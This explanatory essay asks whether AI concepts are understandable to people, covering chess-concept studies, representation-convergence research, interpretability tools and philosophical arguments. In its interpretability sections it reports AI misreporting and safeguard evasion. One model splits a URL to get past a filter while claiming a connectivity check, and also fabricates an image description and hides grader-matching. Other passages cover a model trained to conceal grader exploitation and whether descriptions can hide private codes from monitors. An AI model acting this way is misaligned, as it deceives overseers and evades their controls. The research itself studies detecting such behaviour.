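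The lack of a comparison group is a bigger weakness than the small number of players. The champions may have learned only that AlphaZero often plays strange moves, and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that such experienced players already look for moves that aren't obvious. A second group could have studied unrelated AlphaZero positions before taking the same final test. The researchers did make this comparison with the machine student, so their evidence that the particular concepts helped is stronger for the machine than for the people.

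In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3 anyway. The pawn's advance had weakened the opponent's king, so White could later give up a queen for a knight and a bishop, conventionally nine points for six. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing.

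Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining the two this way was new. A grandmaster called a plan in another puzzle on the same concept "not natural". Schut and colleagues could not give the concept a short name without oversimplifying it, and they admit that it is not obvious what its puzzles have in common. Yet the player who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. This suggests that people can learn something from a machine before anyone can put it into words.

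The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn. The researchers kept only concepts that another program could learn, and chose pupils who were among the best players in the world. They also looked only for concepts that a single direction can represent, so they would have missed any that AlphaZero stores in a more complicated way.

### Reasons to expect shared concepts

Some researchers expect machines and people to arrive at largely the same concepts because they live in the same world. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he argues that the information about a system that matters far away from it is usually much simpler than the system itself. A canister of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but someone across the room who wants to know whether it will burst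 needs little more than its temperature and pressure. Any intelligent system with limited memory would benefit from using such summaries. Wentworth thinks that most human concepts are summaries like these, and that many different kinds of mind would learn approximately the same ones.

A reader of Wentworth's post objected that languages, cultures and academic fields form different abstractions, even though all people have nearly the same kind of brain. Russian, for instance, has separate basic words for light and dark blue. This counts against a single natural set of concepts, but not against people's ability to learn unfamiliar ones, since English speakers learn the Russian distinction easily.

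Whether a summary is good also depends on what a system can sense and do. Pressure is enough for someone who wants to avoid an explosion, but a machine that moved individual molecules would need other concepts. The hypothesis is most convincing for machines that do roughly what people do.

### Measuring similarity between networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall, because the paper treats pictures and sentences as different shadows of the same world.

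They gave three reasons to expect this. Training a network on more tasks leaves fewer internal representations that work well for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which leaves less room for them to differ.

Nobody can compare two networks' activations number by number, because the same position in the two lists may have nothing in common. Huh and colleagues compared which items each network treats as similar. Suppose the items are photographs of animals with captions, and the researchers look at each item's two nearest neighbours. For a beagle, the image network's nearest neighbours are the wolf and the fox, while the language model's are the wolf and the poodle. They share one neighbour out of two, a score of 0.5. The overall measure is

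similarity = average over all items of (shared neighbours / k)

where *k* is the number of neighbours considered. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, with *k* set to 10. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with image networks. The highest score was 0.16, which means that the two networks shared 1.6 of an item's 10 neighbours on average. Random choice would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 shows strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

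They also found that when colours were arranged according to how language models represented the words for them, the result roughly matched the arrangement people perceive. It also matched an arrangement based only on which colours tend to appear near each other in photographs.

A year later, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a practical demonstration in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Language models can summarise a text as a row of numbers called an embedding, and different models normally produce embeddings that can't be compared. The researchers trained a program to convert one model's embeddings into another's without giving it any text that both models had processed. The program converted each embedding into a shared form, and the results pointed in nearly the same direction as the second model's own embeddings. Someone who had only a database of embeddings from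 an unknown model could use this method to learn sensitive facts about the original documents.

This is strong evidence that models do not each organise text in their own way. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar concepts, because the models had all learned from human writing and the representations the program translated were also of human writing.

### How much of the convergence is real

Two 2026 studies found that earlier measurements had made the convergence look stronger than it was. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can appear more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. On some measures, the longer rows of numbers that larger networks produce resemble one another more by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match.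 For two networks with 30 layers each, that means 900 comparisons, and more comparisons make a close match by chance more likely.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and measured the similarity again many times. They took as their threshold τ a score that shuffled data would exceed no more than 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

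(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where *s* is the original score, and anything below the threshold counts as zero. If *s* is 0.40 and τ is 0.30, the corrected score is only 0.14.

After this correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of items no longer showed steady convergence. On one of them, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but on the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. Networks became more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise concludes that networks converge in structure, not in exact distances.

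Koepke, Zverev and colleagues also questioned the nearest-neighbour result in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). In a collection of only 1,024 items, two networks may pick the same neighbour because nothing better is available. If the collection contains just two cars, each will be the other's nearest neighbour in both networks. In a collection of millions, an image network may match a car with another photographed from the same angle, while a language model matches the first car's caption with a caption about the same make.

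When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between networks of the same type held up as the collection grew, so the difficulty of the test can't fully explain the fall. When the researchers counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours, agreement between image and language networks remained steady. They concluded that the two types share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also repeated the original test with newer language models and found that the upward trend had levelled off.

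Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, such as the angle of a car. Huh and colleagues found that longer captions improved agreement, but in the newer study richer captions did not produce agreement on fine details. This is hardly evidence that machines use concepts people can't understand. A photographer and a mechanic might disagree about which two cars are most alike, and each could easily explain why.

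*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and finds that they represent their inputs similarly but diverge in later reasoning. It also reports that models with random weights scored higher for similarity (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so much of the resemblance between models may come from their shared design. Gröger and colleagues found that network size could inflate this measure of similarity, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

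Two networks can also get a perfect similarity score while representing different things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses this as a philosophical problem about what a representation refers to. Suppose every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass. One network might group the pictures by the cows and another by the grass, yet each picture would have the same neighbours in both networks, so the score would be perfect. The difference would show only in a picture that separates the two, such as one of a cow on a beach.

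### Patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people

Image networks sometimes rely on patterns that people would never use. Researchers discovered this through adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference but a network misclassifies them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the networks were responding to real patterns in the data, whereas many had regarded the mistakes as faults in the networks. The paper called these patterns non-robust features, because they help to predict what a picture shows but a tiny change to the picture can reverse them.

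In their best-known experiment, the researchers altered pictures so that a network would misclassify them, then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. A photograph that looked like a cat to people might be labelled "dog". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones, and it classified many of them correctly. The faint alterations must have contained something that distinguishes dogs from cats in ordinary pictures too.

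Non-robust features are the closest thing in the evidence on image networks to a machine concept that people lack, but later work makes them less mysterious. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples don't use these features and instead exploit blind spots in a particular network.

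Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust features "incomprehensible to humans", but their experiment shows more directly that people can't see them. People can't see infrared light, yet they understand it well. A researcher who isolated a non-robust feature could measure it, amplify it until it was visible and find out when it fails. She could predict how a network that relied on it would behave, even if she never recognised a dog by it at a glance. A feature made of thousands of faint correlations with no simpler description would be much harder to learn, because she could record every correlation without finding a general idea in them.

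### Systems that learn without human data

Nearly all the networks in the convergence studies learned from text that people wrote and photographs that people took of subjects that interested them. Their agreement may reflect this common source as much as the structure of the world. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often set out to imitate human abilities, which could make AI look more human than intelligence has to be. They do not expect systems built for a single narrow purpose to converge, because a shortcut may serve that purpose better than a general model of reality.

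AlphaZero is a better test, because it had no human games to copy. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its activations. A second method, which did not start from a list of human concepts, also found several patterns that people could interpret. Many of the human concepts became detectable at about the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing fastest. Human players and AlphaZero therefore seem to have discovered some of the same ideas independently.

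The grandmasters' puzzles showed that the overlap is incomplete. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the conventional values of the pieces, and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They also point out that it learned to find the best move, while people may choose moves that count on an opponent's mistakes or tiredness.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar mixture in another program of grandmaster strength. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". That may be too strong, because failing to find a human concept in a layer does not show that an inhuman one has replaced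 it. A network can discard information about the centre once it has used it to choose a move.

Chess is also an unusually favourable case for shared concepts. People invented it, every player follows the same few rules, and anyone who ignores the king's safety will lose. A system that learned about the physical world from its own sensors and actions would have far more freedom to form different concepts. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that it is largely unexplored whether systems that predict the results of actions converge on similar representations.

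Researchers could train such systems on measurements that nobody had selected or labelled and then repeat the grandmaster experiment with scientists as the pupils. They would need problems with answers they could check. These are harder to find in many sciences than in chess, where AlphaZero's moves were reliable enough for Schut and colleagues to use as the correct answers, and the pupils could play out a line to see why it worked.

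## Translating a model's internal states into words

The chess study represented concepts as directions in AlphaZero's activations, and the grandmasters had to learn them from examples. Someone monitoring a language model needs something quicker, ideally a description in English. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network's activations represent and how they produce its behaviour. Their tools produce anything from a score for a single idea to paragraphs of text.

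### Probes for one chosen idea

A probe takes in a row of activations and gives a score for one idea that researchers chose beforehand. One way to build a probe is to run the model on prompts that involve the idea and on similar prompts that don't, then subtract:

v = (average of h with the idea) − (average of h without it)

where *h* is the row of activations from one layer. The score of a new row is *v* · *h*, calculated as in the chess study. Suppose the two averages are (2, 1, 4) and (1, 1, 2), so *v* is (1, 0, 2). A row of (3, 5, 1) then scores 5, and a row of (1, 6, 0) scores only 1.

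Anthropic built one probe for Mythos 5 from two sentences, one about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI having a conversation. Probes take so little compute that the company ran them on every transcript during most of the training that followed the prediction stage.

A probe can't reveal an idea that nobody thought to look for, and its score may reflect something else that differed between the prompts. The direction from the two sentences about testing, for example, may partly represent a friendly, conversational tone. A probe for boredom unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which Mythos 5 was cheating on a task.

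### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder needs no chosen idea. It takes in the same row of activations and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list that it learned in training. With *m* features, the rebuilt row is

ĥ = z(1)d(1) + z(2)d(2) + … + z(m)d(m)

where d(j) is the direction of feature *j* and z(j), which is never negative, is its strength. In the basic version, training minimises

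‖h − ĥ‖² + λ[z(1) + z(2) + … + z(m)]

The first part is the squared difference between the original row and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths, that keeps most strengths at zero. Suppose *h* is (3, 4) and the list contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The first two rebuild the row exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third rebuilds it alone with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the third.

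The output is a list of numbered features with their strengths. To name a feature, a person or another model reads the passages in which it is strongest and guesses what they have in common.

Several recent results are discouraging. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its trainers had taught it to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that score models, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. The autoencoder, trained only on general text, had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive behind it, and it did not reliably help the agents. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the documents that had created the motive, but an investigator of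 a real model may not know which documents matter.

Anthropic also tried to use sparse autoencoders to measure how often Mythos 5's activations represented a grader during training, but failed. It suspects that the autoencoders had no suitable features or that its method of labelling features was inadequate.

### Tracing features to an output

A list of active features doesn't show which of them caused the output. An attribution graph estimates this for a particular prompt by calculating how much a small change in each feature would alter the score of the next token. If a feature has a strength of 4 and each extra unit adds 0.5 to a token's score, its estimated contribution is 2.

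Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to study a false report by Claude Opus 4.6. The model was given an arithmetic problem and a programming tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph showed that the model had worked out its own answer before using the tool, and that a feature for numbers ending in 91 from that calculation outweighed a feature for 92 from the tool's result. The graph can only trace features that the autoencoder has found, and the effect of changing a feature slightly may not reliably predict the effect of removing it.

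### Words and sentences from activations

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which converts activations directly into a ranked list of words. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in the activations affect the scores of current and later tokens, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The lens uses these averages to list the words that a new set of activations would tend to make the model write. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and "introspect deeply", the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. But the basic lens covers only single-token words, and most of the model's features lie outside the part that the lens can put into words.

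A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, produces sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, takes in a row of activations and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the row. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V(h) is the description and R(V(h)) the rebuilt row. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The researchers report accuracy as

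1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average row)

so if guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor an error of 3, the score is 0.7.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and early runs sometimes ended in garbled text even as the score rose. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This training usually gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

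### From a row of numbers to a rabbit

In one example, Opus 4.6 had to write a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers took the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and inserted them into the verbaliser's prompt where a word would normally go.

The verbaliser described a playful children's verse building up to a joke about an animal, and repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. It also quoted lines that did not exist, including one about painting in a white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues disregard isolated details like this and look for recurring themes. They concluded that the model had already planned its rhyme.

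To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted the original and edited descriptions into two rows, and the researchers subtracted the first from the second to get a direction Δ. They then changed the model's activations at the line break to

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of the row and α sets the strength of the push. When the push was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The change worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activations outright with the row rebuilt from the edited description, the rhyme did not change. The experiment is good evidence that something like a plan for "rabbit" existed at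 the line break, though the description evidently did not capture all of it.

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each row it reads, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA loses little accuracy on lightly retrained versions of the same model, so developers can reuse one. A model with recurrent depth would multiply the number of tokens needed, because each loop produces a new state. At 32 loops per token, describing every state behind a 1,000-token answer would take about 16 million tokens. The NLA would also have to interpret the same layer's numbers at different stages of the calculation, when they might mean different things.

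### Questions put to activations

An NLA's description may not answer a researcher's specific question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations. The roughly one million training examples used questions with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came next.

They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word only 21 per cent of the time, but the best earlier interpretability method managed 4 per cent, and the oracle's training had included no activations from retrained models. The wording of a question can also lead an oracle towards a particular answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording questions to their own oracles changed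 scores by up to 10 per cent, and that wrong answers were harder to recognise than an NLA's mistakes.

### Checking a translation without a dictionary

If a reconstructor can rebuild the activations from a description, the description carries information about them, but it may still mislead a reader. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "cat" whenever the activations represented a dog and "dog" whenever they represented a cat. A reconstructor that had learned the same swap would score perfectly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth.

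Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the descriptions' ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can produce mostly false descriptions even without a private code. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in which researchers prepared one NLA in the usual way and another with summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After reinforcement learning, the first scored 0.70 for reconstruction and the second 0.68, although a grader judged 99.3 per cent of the second one's claims implausible. One likely explanation for the similar scores is that both NLAs usually quoted the last word of the passage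 correctly, which helps the reconstructor a great deal. Reinforcement learning also reduced the share of plausible claims in the normal NLA from 21 to 7.6 per cent. Anthropic's larger NLA for Opus 4.6 did better, with about 64 per cent of its claims about a passage's theme judged plausible, but only 24 per cent of those about details.

Denamganaï tested whether a reader could use such descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from similar but false ones. On a scale where 0 is the score with shuffled evidence and 100 is perfect, a language model reading the descriptions scored 12 for one monitored model and about 25 for another. It scored between 92 and 100 when given the transcript itself. In a separate test, a probe could detect from the activations whether a hint had caused the model's answer, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

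Changing the supposed feature, as in the rabbit experiment, tests whether it affects behaviour. But pushing activations towards a description full of mice might make the word "mouse" more likely for any number of reasons. A second experiment avoids this weakness. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions made the model give odd numbers more often, although the edit added no numbers.

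The same check can expose features that have little effect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) copied the values of five features from one prompt to another to see whether GPT-2 would switch to the verb that suited the first prompt. With a standard sparse autoencoder, this never worked in 512 prompts. Two modified versions succeeded in about 7 and 9 per cent of cases. Failures are hard to interpret because the model may store the same information in other features or layers. Even when the test succeeds, the label may still be wrong, since a direction labelled "deception" might represent secrecy and have many of the same effects.

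A third check is whether a translation helps someone predict what the model will do in a new case. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations and changed the prompts to find the causes. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

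An AI predictor then had to judge whether such changes would alter a model's behaviour. It did no better with activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone, and predictors from other companies gave the same result. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that mattered. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn from these tools why a model acted as it did. It counts less against using them to find out what the activations represent, because a correct description of one state may not reveal what would happen under a different prompt. A wrong explanation can also produce good predictions, as when ancient astronomers predicted eclipses using models that put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

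### What Mythos 5's text left out

Anthropic used probes to pick out suspicious transcripts from Mythos 5's training. It gave these, along with examples of misconduct from other tests, to an AI investigator that looked for conflicts between the model's text and an NLA's descriptions of the model's activations. Researchers use the term "unverbalised awareness" for cases where the activations appear to represent something relevant that the text omits.

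| What Mythos 5 did | What it wrote | What the NLA described |
|---|---|---|
| Split a web address into pieces after a filter had blocked it | It was checking whether the network was reachable | A trick "to bypass URL filter" |
| Answered a question about a missing image | A detailed description of the image | Fabricated content |
| Copied a choice from a solution it had found in the project's files | The choice was reasonable engineering | A justification meant to hide that it was matching the grader |
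| Stopped an exhaustive search after one step | There were no relevant papers | A token budget about to run out |

The web address is the most convincing case, because splitting it up would help get past the filter but would do little to test the connection. The search is less clear, because the model still had 2.43 million tokens left, so either its activations represented a mistaken belief or the NLA invented one. In the image case, the model was not using written reasoning, so it could have disclosed the problem only in its answer. Anthropic warns that an NLA's description may show only that the model associates an idea with its situation, not that it acts on the idea. Anthropic also chose these examples from transcripts that already looked suspicious, so they don't show how common such gaps are.

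Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA detected signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if at least one of 50 sampled tokens showed such a sign, so the percentage depends partly on how many tokens they read. The signs became rarer when they rewrote test questions to sound more realistic, and more common when they pushed the activations towards a direction associated with testing.

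*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that these checks do not show that the state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial wording or an exam format would respond the same way. This is a strong objection to the label, though developers would still want to know about any state that distinguishes tests from real use.

Anthropic compared three measures of Mythos 5's awareness of being tested: an NLA, a set of probes and the model's answers when asked directly whether a conversation was a test. All three could distinguish tests from real use, but they agreed only weakly on which conversations seemed most like tests. Suppressing one direction related to this awareness made the model mention testing less and misbehave more. However, some unrelated directions had effects of similar size on misbehaviour, so the link between misbehaviour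 and test awareness is uncertain.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

These checks work best when people can find out the truth in some other way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked what happens when people have no other way to find out.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look normal to people, but the AI's activations may represent the theft. To find out what the activations represent, the AI's developers train a second program, the reporter, to read them and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They reward the reporter when its answers match those of people who have studied the evidence.

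Training could produce a direct translator, which reports what the activations represent, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the right answer whenever people can judge correctly, so correctly labeled examples can't distinguish them. After the hidden theft, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Labeling mistakes favor the simulator. If people wrongly label 10 of 10,000 examples, a perfect translator matches 9,990 of the labels and a perfect simulator matches all 10,000.

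ARC considered penalising complicated reporters because it expected that reading an answer from the activations would be simpler than simulating a person's reasoning. But if the AI's concepts are very different from ours, translating them could be more complicated than the simulation. ARC wanted a method that would work even in that case, and rejected any proposal that had one plausible counterexample. Someone who expects machines and people to share most concepts can reasonably accept a less demanding standard, at least for present models.

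One reply is to avoid using human judgements. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues searched a model's activations for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, as truth should. Researchers at Google DeepMind later showed that many other properties satisfy the same rule, including what a character in the text believes. A human simulator would also satisfy it, since people's beliefs about the diamond are usually consistent.

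NLAs also avoid training on human judgements, because reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for an accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may therefore report honestly even when the model it describes would not. In their investigation of the model with the hidden motive, agents with an NLA found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data, while agents with other tools succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic.

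But the summaries used to start an NLA's training can reintroduce ARC's problem. Claude writes them by guessing what a model would be thinking, which is close to what a human simulator does. The experiment with false summaries showed that reinforcement learning corrects very little of what the verbaliser learns at this stage. An NLA might therefore reconstruct the activations well while describing what a model would plausibly think in that situation, rather than what this model is thinking.

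Bazzani and Mossing published the most direct recent test, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, in November 2026. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the questions, the model answered more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. The descriptions apparently contained knowledge that the model had but could not state when asked.

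The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the text alone. The researchers also knew all the answers, whereas ARC was concerned with knowledge that no available person or model could check. Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training made the NLA worse at revealing a book's period, even as its reconstructions improved. They suggest that training may replace facts useful to an investigator with details that help more in rebuilding the activations.

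## Whether any intelligence could be beyond human understanding in principle

Better tools may eventually find what probes and natural language autoencoders miss. Some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that part of what an intelligence knows could stay beyond human understanding whatever tools people had. Others think there is no such limit, or that the idea of one makes no sense.

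A limit in principle would remain even for a person with endless time, patience and paper. A proof of 60,000 pages may take eight years to read, but someone could read it, so its length is not such a limit.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known argument for a limit of this kind. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it has no way to form the concepts needed to grasp it. Armadillos are closed to arithmetic, and monkeys presumably to the idea of an electron. He also imagines a mind, perhaps a dog's, whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could watch water freeze but never think of atoms, so it couldn't understand the physics that explains freezing.

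McGinn assumes that human minds evolved with blind spots, and that what exists does not depend on what people can conceive. If so, nothing guarantees that our concepts can capture every truth. The argument is hard to deny, but it shows only that closure is possible.

McGinn argued that people are closed to at least one thing, which is how the brain produces consciousness. People can examine their experiences by introspection, but this doesn't reveal how the experiences depend on the brain. They can also look at the brain, but they see only an object in space, and no spatial property seems to explain an experience. He also didn't think scientists could infer the answer, because they introduce new concepts to explain what they observe, and they can explain everything they observe in a brain without mentioning consciousness. In a later book, McGinn (1993) argued that people are closed to the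 answers to other philosophical problems too.

Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that the thesis is an intuition, not an argument, and fits badly with intellectual history. For example, McGinn himself admits that John Locke now looks wrong to have thought that the true science of matter would always be beyond us. Demircioğlu, in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, accepts that a problem could have a natural solution that people can never find, but argues that McGinn's reasons for thinking we can't find this one conflict with his claim that it is natural.

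Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his reasons don't carry over to what a language model computes. He thought the missing property would never appear in explanations of observable facts, but researchers studying a model are looking for whatever explains its outputs and activations, which are observable. Human minds might still be closed to some explanations for other reasons. McGinn adds that a closed mind may still recognise a problem it can't solve, so people might see that a machine's method worked and never understand why.

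### The talking lion

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy opens a paper on the limits of explanation with a remark by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein: "If a lion could speak, we couldn't understand him." Wittgenstein gave little argument for it. On a common reading, words get their meaning from activities speakers share, such as trading, promising and mourning. A lion does none of these, so a dictionary of its language wouldn't tell us what it meant.

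Lions and people both get hungry, feel pain and raise young, so a lion that said "I'm hungry" while looking at a zebra would be easy to interpret. Wittgenstein's remark that we couldn't understand a talking lion is more persuasive about anything else the lion might say. Language models are almost the opposite case, because they learned our words from our writing but don't live our lives. People can follow what a model writes about promises, but it may be unclear what, if anything, a promise from the model means.

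### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

Yampolskiy (2019) claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that, for some decisions, no person could completely understand any accurate explanation.

Yampolskiy concludes that explanations become less accurate as they become clearer. His example is a program that considers 100 facts about someone who has applied for a loan. An explanation that listed all 100 with their weights would be accurate but useless. One that mentioned only the two most important would be clear, but it would leave out the other 98, which also contributed and might have changed the result.

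However, a short explanation can be completely accurate if it claims less. For example, "You would have got the loan if you had earned £3,000 more" leaves out most of the calculation but may be exactly true, and the bank can check it by running the program again with the higher income.

Yampolskiy also compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing information. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the whole model, and some strings of digits have no shorter version. There are 2^N strings of *N* binary digits, but the number of shorter strings is only

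1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−1) = 2^N − 1

There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one of the eight can't have a shorter code of its own. Most long strings can be shortened by only a few digits, if at all, and fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten or more.

This is true of all possible strings, most of which look like the results of coin tosses. A trained model is not a random string, because training works by finding regularities. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular decision has a short explanation. Yampolskiy anticipates that an AI might restrict itself to decisions it can explain, and objects that it would then sometimes choose a worse one. That may be so, but people could still be given explanations of the decisions it made.

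Yampolskiy also argues from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has true statements that can't be proved within it. If decisions are like mathematical statements and explanations are like proofs, he reasons, some decisions will have no explanation. But Gödel's theorem limits a machine that reasons by proof just as much as it limits people, so it doesn't put the machine's conclusions beyond our understanding. Yampolskiy also says that his comparison need not preserve the meaning of the decisions.

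Finally, he suggests that a concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ compares people with one another, so a concept probably couldn't require a particular score. His point about memory is better. People can hold about seven items in mind at once and a machine can hold billions, so an argument that depended on thousands of facts at the same time might be impossible for any person to follow.

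*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) develops a similar idea. To understand a move in a game, a person has to break the strategy into steps small enough to grasp. An irreducible strategy can't be broken down this way, although people can still check that it wins. The paper's example is AlphaGo's move 37, but a surprising move may have a simple explanation that nobody has thought of yet. The paper also argues that interpretability must fall as predictions approach perfect accuracy. But in much of the history of science, theories became easier to understand as their predictions improved. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, was simpler than the ancient system of circles upon circles and predicted the planets better.

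### More properties than descriptions

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They begin by counting the possible distinctions. A network that can be in *N* different states has 2^N ways to divide those states into ones that have some property and ones that lack it. Ten states give 1,024 divisions, and 300 states give more divisions than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any language has short descriptions for only a tiny fraction of them.

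The same is true of a few packs of cards, which nobody considers beyond human understanding. Nearly all the divisions are arbitrary, and the network doesn't use them, as Pierucci and colleagues themselves say. Experiments are needed to find out whether it uses any divisions that people can't conceive.

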